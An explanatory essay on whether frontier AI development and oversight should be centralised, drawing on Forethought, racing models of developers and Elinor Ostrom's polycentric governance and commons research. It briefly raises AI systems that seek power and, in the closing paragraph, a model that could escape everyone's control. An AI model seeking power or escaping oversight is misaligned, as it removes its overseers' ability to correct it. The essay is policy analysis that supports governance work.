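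A Forethought author answered that one responsible developer might rescue the others, by finding a reliable safety method or by proving that ordinary training produces AI systems that seek power. The reader doubted that companies would give rivals anything so valuable. The author conceded that the balance could shift in favor of fewer developers once AI was superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. Developers have shared warnings about accidents, which fits the author's view, but none has yet had to decide whether to give away a complete solution.

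The two also disagreed about what counts as centralisation, which affects policy. The reader thought that rules strict enough to control who trains which model would amount to centralisation. The author used the word only for a single project that does all the initial training, since only that would give one organisation control of the technology. By this definition, the ten developers in the thought experiment are not centralised, however strict their rule is.

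Forethought disputes the view that rising training costs make a single project inevitable. It argues that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. For instance, if each spent $100 billion on training and total revenue was $250 billion, each would receive $125 billion. Forethought also suggests mixed arrangements. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several projects could need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model.

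Forethought assumed that governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing among Western developers. By December 2026, this assumption looked weaker than it had in 2024, because the White House Accord and the planned standards authority leave each company free to set its own pace. This makes the alternative to a single project look worse than Forethought hoped, but it also suggests that the same government might struggle to design a safe single project.

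### Mergers, computing limits and a public developer

Governments could also reduce the number of developers without leaving only one. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more developers leads them to spend a larger share on speed. A merger that pools its members' resources has the opposite effect. In practice, it could still not help if it caused many of the best safety researchers to lose their jobs or led new companies to enter the market. Competition law would probably also block a merger between leading developers.

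Limits on each developer's computing power make AGI less dangerous only above the model's critical number of developers, and more dangerous below it.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could combine policies, first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. The order matters because extra computing power would make AGI more dangerous if it arrived while there were still too many developers.

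Nobody knows the critical number for frontier AI, which lies where a developer expects neither to gain nor to lose from achieving AGI. In the earlier example, where success is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −200, that happens when the chance of catastrophe is one in three. To tell whether a computing limit would make AGI safer, a regulator would have to know how dangerous developers privately believe AGI is. Even if a limit makes AGI more dangerous, the delay has some value because it gives outsiders more time to prepare.

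The researchers also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes slow private ones. In the same example, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, winning was worth −20 to a company and losing to a rival was worth −80, a difference of 60. If the only competitor is instead a careful public developer with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, losing to it is worth 0.1 × −200 = −20. That is the same as winning, so the company has no reason to race.

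The effect depends on whether the public developer has a real chance of winning. If it would win only a tenth of the races that the company lost, and reckless rivals would win the rest, winning would still be worth 54 more than losing. UChicago Harris sees Switzerland advancing a similar idea, but a small country's project would have to be near the frontier to change how fast the leaders work. Konwinski's plan for a publicly supported research commons has the same difficulty. He wants it to reach the frontier but concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. A government that paid for a strong contender might also be tempted to rush it.

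Gan's model suggests a further reason for doubt. In it, when one of four developers slows down slightly, the others speed up, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one developer makes a believable promise to be careful. The models differ on whether rivals see a more cautious competitor mainly as a safer winner or as easier to beat.

### Polycentric governance

The number of overseers is a separate choice. The best-known case for having several comes from the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues described metropolitan areas as "polycentric", with many centres of authority that are formally independent but adjust to one another. Towns compete for residents, buy services from their neighbours, and settle disputes in shared courts. Reformers at the time wanted to merge the towns into one large government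 to end duplication.

Elinor Ostrom tested that idea on police forces in the 1970s. In Indianapolis, she and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods served by small suburban police departments with similar neighbourhoods served by the large city department. Suburban residents generally reported equal or better service. Crime laboratories and other specialised services needed a larger scale, but small departments could share them. The right size therefore depended on the task. In AI, a hospital may be best placed to monitor its own agents, while only a few national bodies can afford to test a model's ability to design weapons.

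She had earlier studied groundwater near Los Angeles, where cities and companies had pumped so much that seawater was entering the wells. The users formed an association, agreed on the facts, and negotiated cuts, which a court then made binding. An official watermaster reported how much each user pumped. The users also helped create a public district that charged them for refilling the basin. Several bodies shared the work, with no single government in charge, but every user had to obey the same enforced limits.

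Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether several institutions or one main institution should oversee AI internationally. They find that a central institution has more political power and costs less to take part in, since small countries and charities cannot attend every meeting of several institutions. It can also prevent contradictory policies. For example, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

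Central institutions, however, are slow to build. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to negotiate a 26 percent cut in tariffs. A later round with 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38 percent cut, though it also covered more subjects, so the number of parties does not explain the whole delay. A central body must choose between strict rules and wide membership, and it gives lobbyists a single target. But many separate bodies may be no harder to capture, because only powerful companies and countries can send people to all of them.

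Two other considerations could favour either a central body or several separate ones. Countries that dislike one forum can move to another, which may rescue a stalled negotiation or let them escape a strict rule. Separate bodies may also coordinate without central direction, or they may conflict. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would block later attempts. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps.

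Since then, fragmentation has grown. Klein and Patrick (2024) expected a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* describes 2025 as the year the debate turned from international coherence to fragmented regulation. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue whose participants thought this fragmentation needed deliberate mapping and coordination. The incidents of 2026 support this view. California, New York and the EU set different reporting deadlines, and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably fell outside all three sets of rules.

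### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to meet the conditions below, which frontier AI only partly met in December 2026.

| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Partly. The leading developers are few and known, but anyone may run an open-weight model |
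| Those whom the rules affect can help change them | Developers can, but deployers and third parties have much less say |
| Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves | Partly. Companies choose their own auditors, and rivals see little of the results |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Hardly. The voluntary accords have none |
| Disputes have a quick and cheap solution | No shared procedure exists |
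| Governments let users organise themselves | Partly. Competition law makes some agreements risky |
| Small bodies fit inside larger ones | Partly. States, countries and the EU have rules, but few links join them |

Several of these gaps would be easy to close. For instance, the planned standards authority could publish a scale of penalties and give deployers seats on its board. The first condition is harder to meet, since a developer cannot take back published weights.

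Ostrom's cases also had advantages that her conditions do not mention. Water users could see the level in their wells fall year by year, correct a poor rule, and try again, while a new AI capability can appear within months. Local experiments are a good way to learn about fraud or faulty agents, where one jurisdiction's mistake hurts few people and others can copy what works, but a poor way to learn how to contain a model that could escape everyone's control, because the first failure might leave no chance to try again.
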